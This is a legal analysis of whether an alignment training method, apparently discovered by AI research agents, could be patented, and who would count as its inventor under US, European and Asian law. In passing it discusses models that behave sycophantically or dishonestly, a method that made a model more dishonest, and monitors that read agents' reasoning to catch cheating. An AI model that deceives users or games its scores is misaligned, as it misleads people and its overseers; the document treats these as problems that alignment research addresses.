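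Abbott and Thaler defend naming the machine as a matter of honesty. Credit makes no difference to the machine, but they consider it unfair to inventors who did their own work when someone who takes credit for a machine's work is treated as their equal. Misstating who invented something can also be a crime in countries such as the United States and Canada. An applicant who conceived nothing would therefore have to choose between making a false statement and giving up the patent.

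Courts and patent offices have given different reasons for requiring a human inventor. The German Federal Patent Court, whose reasoning the Federal Court of Justice upheld, referred to the "inventor's honour", the recognition inventors receive through their legal right to be named. The Indian office reasoned that an inventor must be able to hold and transfer rights. According to Balsters's *AI-assisted inventions*, the Swiss court regarded consciousness as a requirement for inventing, which AI cannot meet. The Federal Circuit took no position on whether AI inventors would be desirable and left any change to Congress.

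German judges and the European Patent Office also deny that patent law has a gap to fill. They reason that a person has always contributed something, so applicants can name that person and still obtain a patent. Whether this answers Abbott and Thaler depends on how much the person must have done to count as an inventor. In Germany a significant influence on the result is enough, so few AI-generated inventions will lack an inventor. American law requires conception, and a person can set up a successful search without having had the inventive idea, so some inventions may have no inventor.

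The 2026 European decision gives some support to the worry about honesty. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the office does not check whether the named person really devised the invention, and advises applicants to name a human without adding comments that contradict this. An applicant who says nothing about the machine's role therefore has an easier time than one who fully describes it. Germany's approach is better because it lets applicants mention the machine as long as the form clearly presents a person as the inventor.

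The arguments about incentives are weaker for alignment techniques than for medicines. Agents found the deception method within days, and a rival could test it cheaply on its own model, with no clinical trial to pay for. Anthropic also published the method without relying on a patent. A company might be less willing to publish a technique that gave it a larger commercial advantage, and the case for rewarding disclosure would then be stronger.

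### Naming the agent on the deception method

An application that named Anthropic's agent as sole inventor of the deception method would fail in nearly every country. The USPTO would treat it as incomplete and ask for a human inventor. In Britain it would lapse after 16 months, and the European Patent Office would refuse it for lack of a valid inventor. Owning the agent would not help Anthropic. Even Israel, which does not require applicants to disclose an inventor, turned down Thaler's application.

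South Africa might register a patent that names an AI system as the inventor, but the patent would have no force elsewhere, so a laboratory training its models in California or London could ignore it. To control the method through patents in the main AI markets, Anthropic would have to name a human inventor, and in the United States that person must have conceived the method.

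## Can a person who ran the agents be the inventor?

Under US law, a person who ran AI agents can be the inventor of what the agents found, but only if that person conceived it. The USPTO issued guidance to its examiners in February 2024 on applying this rule to work done with AI, and replaced it with different guidance in November 2025. Both versions assume that a person uses AI while inventing, and neither deals directly with agents that choose an approach, write the code and test the result before anyone has read about it.

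### The 2024 guidance

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) conceded that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them. Because the law recognises only human inventors, the guidance told examiners to focus on what the people had done. A person who used AI qualified as an inventor by making a "significant contribution" to the invention.

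To judge significance, the USPTO borrowed the Pannu factors, which come from Pannu v. Iolab (1998), a dispute over an artificial lens for the eye. Courts use them to decide which members of a team are joint inventors. Each joint inventor must:

- contribute in some significant way to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to making it work
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
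- do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the field to the real inventors

Someone who fails any one of these tests is not an inventor. The USPTO applied them even to a person working alone with an AI system, where there was no other person's contribution to compare.

The USPTO required examiners to check whether a person had contributed significantly to each of a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what its holder can forbid. If no one had, the applicant had to cancel or rewrite the claim.

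The USPTO also set out principles for hard cases. Giving an AI system a problem to solve does not make someone an inventor, but constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might. Recognising that the output is an invention is not necessarily enough, particularly when its usefulness would be apparent to any skilled person, but someone who then changes the output significantly may qualify. So may someone who designs or trains an AI system to get a particular solution to a specific problem. Merely owning or overseeing the system does not make someone an inventor. WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) describes two worked examples that the office published, one about a part for a remote-controlled car and one about a cancer drug. In both, the people had to recognise and appreciate the invention as well as contribute to it.

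### The 2025 guidance

The USPTO withdrew all of this in November 2025. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach* reports that the office was carrying out a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to revise the previous administration's policies to promote American leadership in AI.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the Pannu factors are for deciding whether multiple people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so the factors don't apply when one person works with AI. That person is the inventor if they conceived the invention, under the same standard as for any other invention. If several people took part, the Pannu factors still determine which of them are inventors.

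To conceive an invention, a person must form "a definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. A "general goal or research plan" is not enough. The person must know every element that the patent claim's wording requires, and the idea must be clear enough that anyone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Courts also ask whether the person could describe the invention in detail.

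The wording comes from Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories (1994), a case about the HIV drug AZT. The company had the idea of using AZT against HIV, and government scientists tested it. The Federal Circuit held that the company had conceived most of the disputed inventions before the tests, although it did not yet know whether the drug would work. An inventor can therefore leave testing to someone else and, by the same logic, to an agent.

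The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says they may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain the tools of the human who conceived the invention. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are its true inventors. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO included the same presumption but told examiners to consider evidence against it carefully. It has since dropped that instruction. The new notice calls for rejecting only applications that name an AI system as an inventor.

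This makes it easier to get a patent from the USPTO, but the formal test for a person working alone became stricter. In 2024 the person had to contribute only a significant part of the idea, but since 2025 they must have had the whole invention in mind. The USPTO has not explained what happens if an agent came up with half of it.

### Three people and the deception method

Suppose Anthropic had applied for a patent on the deception method with these four claims:

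1. Training a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.
2. Claim 1, with training examples in which the model corrects a false statement and others in which it accepts a true one.
3. Claim 2, with the false and true examples matched so that they differ only in whether the planted statement is true.
4. Claim 3, with an added step that stops the trained model from getting worse at following instructions.

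The issue here is whether anyone could truthfully sign as the inventor, which is separate from whether the claims are new and inventive enough for a patent.

**The briefing author** chose the benchmarks and wrote instructions telling the agents which failure to fix and which scores to improve. The template that Chen and colleagues print also includes a warning that refusing, hedging or always rejecting cannot raise the score. All of this describes a goal. In re VerHoef, a 2018 case, shows how courts treat that kind of contribution. VerHoef was designing a harness for his dog and realized that its cord had to connect to the dog's toes, but someone else suggested how to connect it. Recognizing the problem did not make VerHoef the sole inventor, because the other person's solution was a significant contribution.

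The briefing author's one better argument is that the ban on copying from a larger model may have pushed the agents towards using the target model's own answers. That is one of the deception method's main features, and 74% of all the methods the agents proposed shared it. But ruling out one source of training data falls short of deciding what to build from another. The briefing author could more plausibly be an inventor of the test set-up, such as a way to score candidate methods against several benchmarks and a hidden one, because people designed that.

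**The proposer** is a human researcher whose idea the agents started from, as they did in some of the study's runs. Suppose one of these runs had begun with the best human proposal for deception and ended with the deception method. The proposal covers claim 1, although other researchers had already published that idea. It also covers claim 2, because it includes control examples in which the pressure points towards the truth or the model can safely rely on a true statement. There are about a quarter as many of these as pressured examples.

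Claim 3 is harder for the proposer. The human proposal makes false statements by swapping a wrong answer into a sentence from a science quiz, but it doesn't require each one to be paired with an otherwise identical true statement, as the agent's mini-paper does. A proposer who did not have that element in mind fails the 2025 test for claim 3. The 2024 guidance was more favourable, because it counted a person who had supplied an "essential building block". It relied on Dana-Farber v. Ono (2020), in which two scientists were joint inventors of a cancer treatment that they had not conceived themselves, because they had discovered how tumours use a particular protein to hold back the immune system. But that rule is about joint inventors, and under the 2025 guidance a lone proposer has no joint inventor.

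The proposer's safest claims would cover parts of the proposal that the deception method lacks, such as concentrating training on prompts where the model has already given in to pressure, or scaling the update back towards the original model if its general ability suffers. The proposal describes the objective, data and settings in enough detail for a competent engineer to run it, so the proposer had conceived that version before any agent worked on it, much as the AZT company had.

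**The reader** studied the winning mini-paper and improved its method. If the reader worked out a remedy for the drop in instruction following that Chen and colleagues measured, the reader would be the inventor of claim 4. Inventors often start from something they have read about and still conceive the improved version. The remedy would have to be more than a different learning rate, since that adjustment takes only ordinary skill. A patent with only claim 4 would be narrow, because a rival could train its models with the unimproved method without infringing it.

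| Claim | Briefing author | Proposer | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same answer with or without pressure | No | Yes, but others published it first | Only if understanding counts as conceiving |
| 2. Correct false statements, accept true ones | No | Yes | Only if understanding counts as conceiving |
| 3. Matched true and false examples | No | Probably not alone | Only if understanding counts as conceiving |
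| 4. Added remedy | No | No | Yes, if it takes more than ordinary skill |

Claim 3 holds most of what the agent added, and its fate depends on the condition in the last column.

### Is it enough to understand the agent's idea?

On one reading of the law, a person who adopts an idea that a tool produced, and fully understands it, has conceived it. The 2025 guidance gives this reading considerable support. The USPTO accepts that AI systems "generate ideas", and it quotes older cases in which inventors could "use the services, ideas, and aid of others" without sharing the credit. In one of them, the 1853 case on Samuel Morse's telegraph, the Supreme Court wrote that it made no difference whether an inventor got his information from books or from conversation with skilled people. The reader of the mini-paper knows every element of claim 3, can describe it in detail and could hand it to an engineer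 who would need only ordinary skill to carry it out. The usual objection to patenting somebody else's idea is that it robs the real inventor, and here there is no such person.

On the opposite reading, nobody conceived claim 3, so nobody can patent it. Conception is the *formation* of an idea in someone's mind, and the reader received this one already formed. The USPTO's sentence about tools describes them as used by "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes the point in dispute. Morse gathered information from others but made the invention himself. The withdrawn 2024 guidance cited a closer parallel, Solvay v. Honeywell (2010), where Honeywell's engineers had followed a process developed by Russian researchers. The court held that taking over another's invention and appreciating it was not conception.

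The USPTO's rule for plant patents also favours this reading. Its 2025 guidance requires the inventor to have contributed to creating the plant, in addition to appreciating what was unique about it and reproducing it. The rule comes from In re Beineke (2012), which concerned oak trees the applicant had found growing in a yard, and the USPTO also applies it to plants developed with AI. A laboratory that discovers a remarkable method in its agents' output is in much the same position as someone who discovers a remarkable tree. Plant patents have their own statute, so a court need not apply the rule to training methods. But the USPTO says that AI does not change the inventorship standard for any kind of patent, and it would be strange if understanding a discovery were enough for software but not for plants.

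The reading that denies a patent seems stronger when an agent delivers a complete method. If understanding a method were enough to conceive it, every careful reader of the published mini-paper, including engineers at rival companies, would have conceived claim 3, and the law would need another reason to prefer Anthropic's employee. Limiting the right to the person who ran the tool would reward running it, which the USPTO treated as insufficient in 2024 and which has little to do with having an idea.

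Choosing among an agent's candidates falls in between. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* argues that choosing can show conception if the engineer can explain why the chosen candidate succeeds and the rejected ones fail, because this amounts to describing the invention in the detail the law requires. In the August study, a rule did most of the choosing. A laboratory that wanted patents could instead have its researchers choose and record their reasons.

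*AI Is Inventing Molecules*, an article about AI in drug discovery by the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, objects that the 2025 guidance merges the question of who conceived an invention with the question of who may lawfully be named as its inventor. Only a human may be named, but the human's conception may have been "nonexistent or incomplete", and in that case the patent office could grant patents that later fail in court. The firm wants Congress to let an invention's owner apply without identifying an inventor, by replacing "individual" in the statute with "inventive entity" and dropping the inventor's oath. Anthropic could then apply for a patent on the deception method without settling who had the idea, if the law also treated the company as the owner.

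Until Congress acts, the courts will decide, and the USPTO's guidance does not bind them. The USPTO said in 2024 that its guidance lacked the force of law, and the 2025 notice is also an instruction to examiners. Thaler v. Vidal did not settle how the law treats people who invent with AI. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises an alert from the US law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm expects defendants in patent cases to argue often that an invention had no human inventor, and it notes that judges have not yet ruled on the USPTO's approach.

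### Fortress Iron and errors that nobody can correct

Patent owners have more to lose after Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties, an April 2026 ruling about deck railings. Fortress's two patents on a barrier made of vertical cables named its owner and one of its employees as inventors. After suing a competitor, Fortress conceded that two men at a Chinese quality-control firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, had also contributed to the invention. Fortress found Lin and added him as an inventor, but nobody could find Huang, who had left his job years before.

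Section 256 of the Patent Act lets an owner correct the list of inventors, but a court may order a correction only after notice and a hearing for everyone concerned. Fortress argued that Huang was not a concerned party because being added could only benefit him. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit disagreed and held both patents invalid. Under the statute, omitting an inventor does not invalidate a patent "if it can be corrected", and the judges inferred that an error that cannot be corrected does. The court added that naming only some of the true inventors is not enough, because the Act grants patents to "whoever" invents and "'Whoever' does not mean less than all."

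Lawyers soon applied this to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) describes a hypothetical patent that names human inventors, followed by a lawsuit in which the evidence shows that an AI system conceived the whole invention. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding Huang, but an AI system can never be named as an inventor, so there would be nobody to name in place of the listed humans. Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026) reaches the same result for a drug that AI conceived and people only tested.

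Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* starts from the same two rulings and defends the USPTO. If an AI system could be a true joint inventor, every patent that left it out would be invalid, and no owner could correct the omission. Since inventors use software all the time, this would cast doubt on a large number of existing patents. The law firm concludes that courts should treat AI as a tool and leave any change to Congress. This is reasonable as a prediction, because judges may well avoid a rule that endangers so many patents. It does less to show that a human conceived any particular invention, so it can rule out the agent as an inventor without establishing that a person is one.

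How much Fortress Iron adds to existing law depends on what the people did. If a person conceived the whole claim and an agent only helped, no inventor is missing from the patent, because an agent cannot legally be an inventor under Thaler v. Vidal. If no person conceived the claim, it was already vulnerable, and Fortress Iron confirms that Section 256 cannot save it. The ruling is more worrying when a person and an agent each supplied part of the idea. A court could hold that the person's part is enough, or that partial conception does not count as conception.

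According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody goes further and reads Fortress Iron to mean that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including claims that people did conceive. For the deception method, claim 3 could then invalidate claim 4. The ruling does not establish this. It concerned a human inventor left off the patent's list of inventors, which covers the whole patent. When no human conceived a claim, no name is missing from that list. Under the 2024 guidance, inventorship was improper in any patent containing such a claim, but the remedy was to reject or remove only that claim. An applicant could avoid the risk by leaving claim 3 out or putting it in a separate patent.

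Fortress Iron applies directly to the proposer, who is human. The August study recruited its researchers through Surge AI, an outside company, and a second expert reviewed each proposal and could correct it. If Anthropic patented a method that grew out of one of these proposals, it might have to name the researcher as an inventor, and possibly the reviewer if the corrections were inventive. Leaving either of them out would repeat Fortress's mistake with Huang. Their contracts would also matter, because a co-inventor who has not assigned their rights can license the patent to anyone.

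### Logs and mini-papers as evidence

Baker Botts' *Patent Invalidity Due to Incorrect Inventorship* explains that courts presume an issued patent names the right inventors, and that a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. A person who claims to be an omitted inventor generally needs more than their own testimony, and documents from the time of the invention carry particular weight. IPWatchdog points out that poor records can protect a patent owner, because they may leave a challenger with no evidence that the named inventor did not conceive the invention. The presumption doesn't help the owner when a buyer or licensee examines the patent, or in a proceeding where the owner has to prove who invented what.

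Research agents tend to leave very good records. The August harness froze each mini-paper, saved the agents' written reasoning, tied each approval to the exact code, and stored a copy of that code with the result. For claim 3, a defendant could produce a dated document in which the agent describes the matched examples and explains why they should work. Courts look for this sort of detailed description as proof of conception, and an AI system wrote it. Unless Anthropic had an earlier human document with the same idea, the presumption in favour of a named employee would probably fail. Chen and colleagues have also published the mini-paper under a heading that credits it to the agents.

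The same records would help the proposer. Surge AI's form recorded each proposal before any agent worked on it, and the company tracked the time spent and checked for originality. Comparing the proposal with the final code would show which elements were already in the proposal.

A person who contributed by reading and understanding the agents' output has the weakest paper trail, because understanding leaves no record. A request to "fix the loss in instruction following" would show that the person had a goal and the agent supplied the solution. Nixon Peabody distinguishes between prompts in a similar way, according to 商傳媒. Giving an AI system particular cancer patients' genetic data and telling it to find genes that meet stated conditions supports the person's claim to be the inventor. Asking it to find every possible therapy in cancer data does not, unless the person then does some creative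 selection or testing. IPWatchdog recommends that the inventor write a dated statement describing the solution and what the AI did and did not contribute, and keep the rejected options with the reasons for rejecting them. Eckert Seamans' *Intellectual Property Update* (2025) advises companies to log prompts and versions in case they later have to prove human inventorship.

Crowell & Moring advises anyone accused of infringement to ask in litigation how the patent owner used AI. Applicants also have a duty to tell the USPTO what they know that bears on whether it should grant the patent. In 2024 guidance, the office gave the example of evidence that an AI system had made the contribution credited to a named inventor. The USPTO has since withdrawn that guidance, but the duty comes from an older regulation and still applies. Thomson Reuters warns that a company that knew of an invention's AI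 origin and named humans anyway could face a charge of inequitable conduct (deceiving the patent office), which makes a patent unenforceable. IPWatchdog considers this risk smaller, since the challenger has to prove a specific intent to deceive. The risk would be larger for a laboratory whose own published study credits the agents.

Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers and investors should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk and lower the price accordingly. This gives companies a reason to record what their researchers thought. It may also tempt some to keep less of what their agents wrote, which would hurt safety because monitors rely on the agents' written reasoning to catch cheating.

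### Europe, Japan and China

Other countries also require a human inventor but apply different tests. Germany's test of significant influence and the European Patent Office's test of causal contribution are both looser than the US test of conception. The briefing author and the reader might therefore qualify as inventors in Europe, though they probably wouldn't in the United States. It is unclear how small a contribution is enough in Europe.

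Japanese courts look for the person who contributed creatively to the characteristic part of an invention, the part that sets it apart from earlier work. China's patent regulations similarly require a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features, and they exclude people who only organised the work, provided facilities or did auxiliary tasks. In the deception method, the matched true and false examples come closest to meeting either description. The proposer would have the same trouble with them under Japanese or Chinese law as under US law, and the briefing author would closely resemble the organiser whom the Chinese regulations exclude.

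These differences could cause trouble for a company that files in several countries. Applicants often file in one country first and then claim that filing date elsewhere, so that anything published in between does not count against them. The 2025 guidance allows this in the United States only if the two applications share at least one human inventor. If Anthropic named the briefing author in Germany and the reader in the United States, the American application could not claim the German date.

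## Would the technique pass the other tests for a patent, and would the patent be used?

Suppose a person did conceive the deception method, and Anthropic applied for a patent before publishing it. The method would still have to be new, not obvious, and something patents can cover, and the application would have to teach others how to carry it out. If the patent were granted, Anthropic would need a way to find out who was using the method.

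The four hypothetical claims would fare differently. Claim 1 covers giving the same answer with or without pressure, claim 2 covers correcting false statements and accepting true ones, claim 3 covers matched true and false examples, and claim 4 covers a remedy for the loss in instruction following.

### Can a patent cover a training method?

The US Patent Act allows patents on processes, but the Supreme Court excludes abstract ideas, including mathematics. Training a neural network consists of calculation, so this exclusion is an obstacle to patents on training methods. Since Alice v. CLS Bank (2014), courts have asked whether a claim is essentially about an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an "inventive concept" that makes it more than a patent on the idea itself.

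The most helpful decision for an alignment patent is Ex parte Desjardins, which concerned a Google DeepMind application. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method trains one model on a series of tasks, adjusting its parameters to improve on the new task while protecting its performance on earlier ones. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the examiner objected only that the claims were obvious. In March 2025 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's internal tribunal, agreed and, on its own initiative, added that the method was an abstract idea and so ineligible for a patent. An Appeals Review Panel threw out the abstract-idea objection that September, and the USPTO made the panel's decision precedential in November.

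The panel accepted that DeepMind's claims contained a mathematical idea, but held that the claims as a whole put the mathematics to practical use. The application explained that the trained model kept its earlier skills, and that the system needed less storage and became simpler. The panel treated these as improvements in how the model itself works. Kim (2025), the USPTO's deputy commissioner for patents, then wrote the decision into the manual that examiners follow, in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*. Kim told examiners not to judge claims at so general a level that they overlook technical details, but also that a bare assertion of an improvement is not enough and the claim must include the steps that produce it.

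DeepMind did not get its patent from this ruling, because the panel left the obviousness rejection in place. The USPTO's notice about the decision, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision addressing AI*, concluded from that outcome that the tests for novelty, obviousness and disclosure are the right tools for limiting patents to their proper scope.

The Federal Circuit had been stricter five months earlier in Recentive v. Fox. Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to draw up event schedules and "network maps", which determine what television stations show in each region. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* says the court was applying the Alice test to machine learning patents for the first time. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit*, the judges held that a patent cannot cover "established methods of machine learning"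 merely applied to "new data environments". They added that repeated training and adjustment are part of all machine learning, so these steps can't supply the inventive concept. The court limited its holding to patents that disclose no improvement in the machine learning itself.

Recentive asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had confused eligibility with novelty and obviousness, and had added a disclosure requirement by asking how the machine learning achieved its improvement (Fed Circuit Blog, *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*). The USPTO's notice on Desjardins partly supports that view. According to the Supreme Court docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025), the Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in July 2025 and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 8 December, three days after Kim's memo. Examiners therefore work from Desjardins,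 but judges in infringement suits have to follow Recentive.

The deception method falls between the two. Like DeepMind's method, it changes how a model works, and it includes examples meant to protect an ability the model already had. But its training procedure is standard, and only the data is new. A defendant would argue that Recentive rules out patents on feeding new examples to an established procedure. Anthropic would reply that the patents in Recentive used machine learning to make better television schedules, whereas the paired examples make a better model. That reply seems right, and it helps claim 3 most, because claim 3 sets out a particular way of getting the result. Claim 1 states little more than the result, and claim 4, as worded, doesn't specify the added step. DeepMind's claim also described part of the training by its effect, so an examiner might allow claim 4 where a court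 would not.

A method of testing models would be harder to patent than a method of training them. In Electric Power Group v. Alstom (2016), the Federal Circuit held that collecting information, analysing it and displaying the result is an abstract idea, and scoring a model against several benchmarks comes close to that. This is a problem for the people who ran Anthropic's study, because their best case for being inventors is for the test set-up.

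In Europe, the obstacle is instead inventive step, the equivalent of the obviousness test. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but the European Patent Office lets almost any method past this exclusion if it runs on a computer. When assessing inventive step, however, the office counts only features that help to solve a technical problem. Its examination guidelines treat AI models as abstract mathematics that can become technical through their use, for example in a heart monitor that detects irregular heartbeats. Classifying documents by their text alone does not count as technical. Getting a chatbot to stick to the right capital of Australia looks more like classifying documents than monitoring a heart. If the office agreed, the paired examples would contribute nothing to inventive step, however clever they were. Anthropic could improve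 its chances by limiting the claims to a technical use, such as a model that operates machinery and has to report its state truthfully.

### Is a technique obvious if agents keep finding it?

A claim fails if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, on the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This hypothetical person knows all the relevant prior art (what was already public) but has only ordinary creativity. In KSR v. Teleflex (2007), the Supreme Court held that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it only yields predictable results. The Court added that when a problem has a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a person of ordinary skill has good reason to try them.

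Claim 1 is not new, because much of the deception method was already public. Chen and colleagues print two proposals, one from a human researcher and one from an agent, and both cite a 2024 paper that trained a model to give its usual answer when a prompt contained a misleading hint. The human proposal also cites a 2025 paper that did much the same with Gemma-2-2B itself and raised its score for resisting sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62.

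Claim 2 is probably obvious. The human researcher included true statements as controls, reasoning that a model trained only to resist pressure might start contradicting users automatically. That researcher and the agent reached the same solution separately, and US courts treat near-simultaneous independent invention as some evidence of obviousness.

Claim 3 has the best chance, because the human proposal doesn't pair each false statement with an otherwise identical true one. However, matched pairs are a common tool. Across all ten failures, 55% of the agents' methods used near-identical examples that differed only in the feature of interest, such as whether the user applied pressure. The agent's own step was to make truth the feature that differed, and to use that difference to teach the model when to correct a statement. It is a close question whether a skilled researcher would have taken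 that step.

The way the agents searched gives a challenger more evidence that the technique was obvious. For each failure, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into seven to ten families drawn from earlier research, and most searches settled largely on one family. They measured the spread on jailbreaks in bits, where 0 means that every recent method belongs to one family and 3 means an even spread across all eight. The spread fell to about 0.4 whether the agents started from one human idea, five or none. A short list of known approaches, with independent teams choosing the same one, looks much like the finite set of solutions in KSR.

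But agreeing on a family of methods still leaves the recipe open, and the results within a family were hard to predict. One of the weakest methods for reducing deception scored slightly above zero on the benchmarks but made Gemma more dishonest in the open-ended audit (8.1 out of 10, against 7.5 before training). A challenger has to show that a skilled person would have had a reasonable expectation of success, and this result makes that harder. Other people's failed attempts also count against obviousness. On three of the seven alignment failures that the human researchers tackled, none of their ideas both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. This evidence is weaker than usual because each researcher had only one attempt.

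The study's own novelty ratings would also come up in court, because whether a researcher who knows the literature could have predicted a method is close to the legal question of obviousness. Anthropic's AI judges gave the winning method for sycophancy 39 out of 100, which the rubric labels "obvious combination", and the winning method for power seeking 42, just above that band. A defendant would quote that label, but it should not carry much weight, because the judges rated only the core mechanism of each method, whereas a court has to consider every element of a claim together.

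Anthropic could point out that the Patent Act forbids refusing a patent because of how the inventor arrived at the invention, so finding a method through 150 automated attempts doesn't make it obvious. Obviousness depends on what a person of ordinary skill could have done, which may depend on whether that person has research agents too.

US judges decide the level of ordinary skill from evidence about the field, including how people in it usually solve problems and how quickly it moves, so the tools they commonly use can count. By August 2026 a challenger could already have argued that agents were a common tool, citing Anthropic's April study and PostTrainBench, a benchmark from other researchers that measures how well agents train language models. Now that Anthropic has made its harness public, the argument will be stronger against later applications.

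Ryan Abbott, who brought the DABUS cases with Stephen Thaler, has argued that once inventive machines are the standard way of doing research in a field, obviousness should depend on what such a machine would find. The argument for this standard is that patents are supposed to encourage inventions the public would not otherwise get. If any laboratory's agents would find a method within a working day, a 20-year monopoly on it gives the public nothing in return. One objection is that agents improve every few months, so the standard would keep rising. Another is that a standard based on the strongest private models would treat as ordinary a capability that only a few companies have.

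The sensible middle course is to assume the agents commonly used in the field on the filing date. A court could then rely on an experiment in which such agents, given only the literature available on that date, are run several times on the same failure to see how often they arrive at the claimed method. The method must not appear in the training data of the agents' underlying model, so a newer model could not be used. For the deception method, some of this evidence may already exist. Chen and colleagues carried out 60 runs across the seven failures, with and without human guidance, and a court could count from the records how many of the deception runs built pairs of true and false statements.

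### What must the application reveal?

A US application must describe the invention and enable a person of ordinary skill to make and use it without undue experimentation. The Supreme Court applied the enablement requirement strictly in Amgen v. Sanofi (2023), a case about cholesterol drugs. Amgen had claimed every antibody that attaches to a certain part of a protein and blocks its effect, but listed the make-up of only 26. The court held that the more a patent claims, the more it must enable, and that Amgen had left others to find the remaining antibodies by trial and error.

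The agents' mini-papers come close to what a patent office would want. A monitor rejected any mini-paper that left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the run, such as the training objective or how the agent built its data. But the mini-paper on deception omits some numbers that are in the code, including how many examples of each kind to use. A patent application would need to state them or include the program. The mini-paper also has no results, because the agent wrote it before training. Kim's memo calls for enough detail that a skilled reader would recognise the improvement, so adding the scores would help Anthropic's application.

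The scores would support some claims better than others. They show that the method worked on Gemma-2-2B and on a model about 4.5 times larger, but claim 3 covers any language model. In Anthropic's April study, a method that had done well on small models produced no significant improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. A rival would cite that result and Amgen to argue that claim 3 is too broad. For claim 4, the application would have to describe a remedy that works, because the deception method reduced Gemma's ability to follow instructions.

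The enablement and obviousness tests use the same person of ordinary skill. If that person has research agents that can fill in missing settings overnight, an application can give less detail and still enable a broad claim, but more inventions become obvious. A patent owner should not be able to assume that this person has agents for one test but not the other.

A patent application doesn't have to disclose everything Anthropic learned. It can leave out failed attempts, and a patent on a testing method would explain how to build the test without listing the questions, which would lose their value if developers trained models on them. Patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing, but an applicant who files only in the United States can ask the USPTO to hold back publication until it grants the patent.

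### Could Anthropic prove that a rival used the method?

A rival trains its models on its own computers, and outsiders see only how the finished model behaves. The deception method might leave a trace, because its training examples open each correction with a fixed phrase of three to five words. A rival's model that often used the same phrase would raise suspicion. But the rival could choose different words and still infringe claim 3, which covers the pairing and not the phrase. It also would not prove much if the rival's model corrected false statements and accepted true ones, because training based on the human proposal and many other methods would aim for the same behaviour without the exact pairs.

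To get access to a rival's training records, Anthropic would first have to file a lawsuit alleging enough facts to make infringement plausible. The best sources for those facts would be the rival's own research papers and safety reports, or a former employee. The laboratories that describe their safety training most openly would therefore face the greatest risk of a lawsuit, which would give them a reason to publish less.

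If the case got that far and the rival had used research agents, the agents' logs might contain strong evidence against it. Patent owners can sometimes rely on a rule that makes the accused company prove it did not use a patented process, but that rule applies to products made by the process, and courts may not treat a model as a product.

A company infringes a US process patent by using the process in the United States, so a rival could avoid infringement by training its model in another country and then offering it to American users. Anthropic would need patents wherever its rivals have data centres, and some of those countries may not accept the method as patentable or the named person as its inventor.

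Agents could also increase the damages a company owes if it loses an infringement suit. A US court can award up to three times the ordinary damages for wilful infringement, which generally requires that the company knew about the patent. Many software companies therefore discourage their engineers from reading patents, but research agents routinely search the literature. If an agent read a patent and summarised it in a shared survey like the one Anthropic's agents used, the company would have a dated record of the patent in its own files. The patent owner would argue that this shows the company knew about the patent. The company would answer that wilfulness depends on what people intended, and that no person had read the summary. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

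A laboratory could keep patents out of its agents' searches, probably with little harm to the research. When Chen and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access in a test on sycophancy, they detected no loss as long as the agents still had a literature review prepared in advance. Each condition was run only once, so this is only suggestive. The filter would carry a legal risk, because courts treat deliberate avoidance of a likely patent as knowledge of it. A general filter seems defensible, but one that a company installed after receiving a warning letter does not. Either filter would also prevent agents from learning from patents, which defeats the purpose of making inventors disclose their inventions.

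Even a winning lawsuit might bring in little money. The minimum award is a reasonable royalty, and a rival would not have paid much for a method that had good substitutes. In the audit for dishonesty, a method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard did as well as the winner, which would be strong evidence for a low royalty. Anthropic might instead seek a court order to stop the rival from using the method. Since eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a patent owner has had to show that such an order would not harm the public interest, and a judge might hesitate to make a company remove training that keeps its model honest.

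### Who holds patents on alignment techniques?

The leading laboratories gave away the best-known alignment methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training steers the first model towards answers that score well. In constitutional training, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) explains that OpenAI published RLHF without patenting it, which prevents anyone, including OpenAI, from patenting the basic method later.

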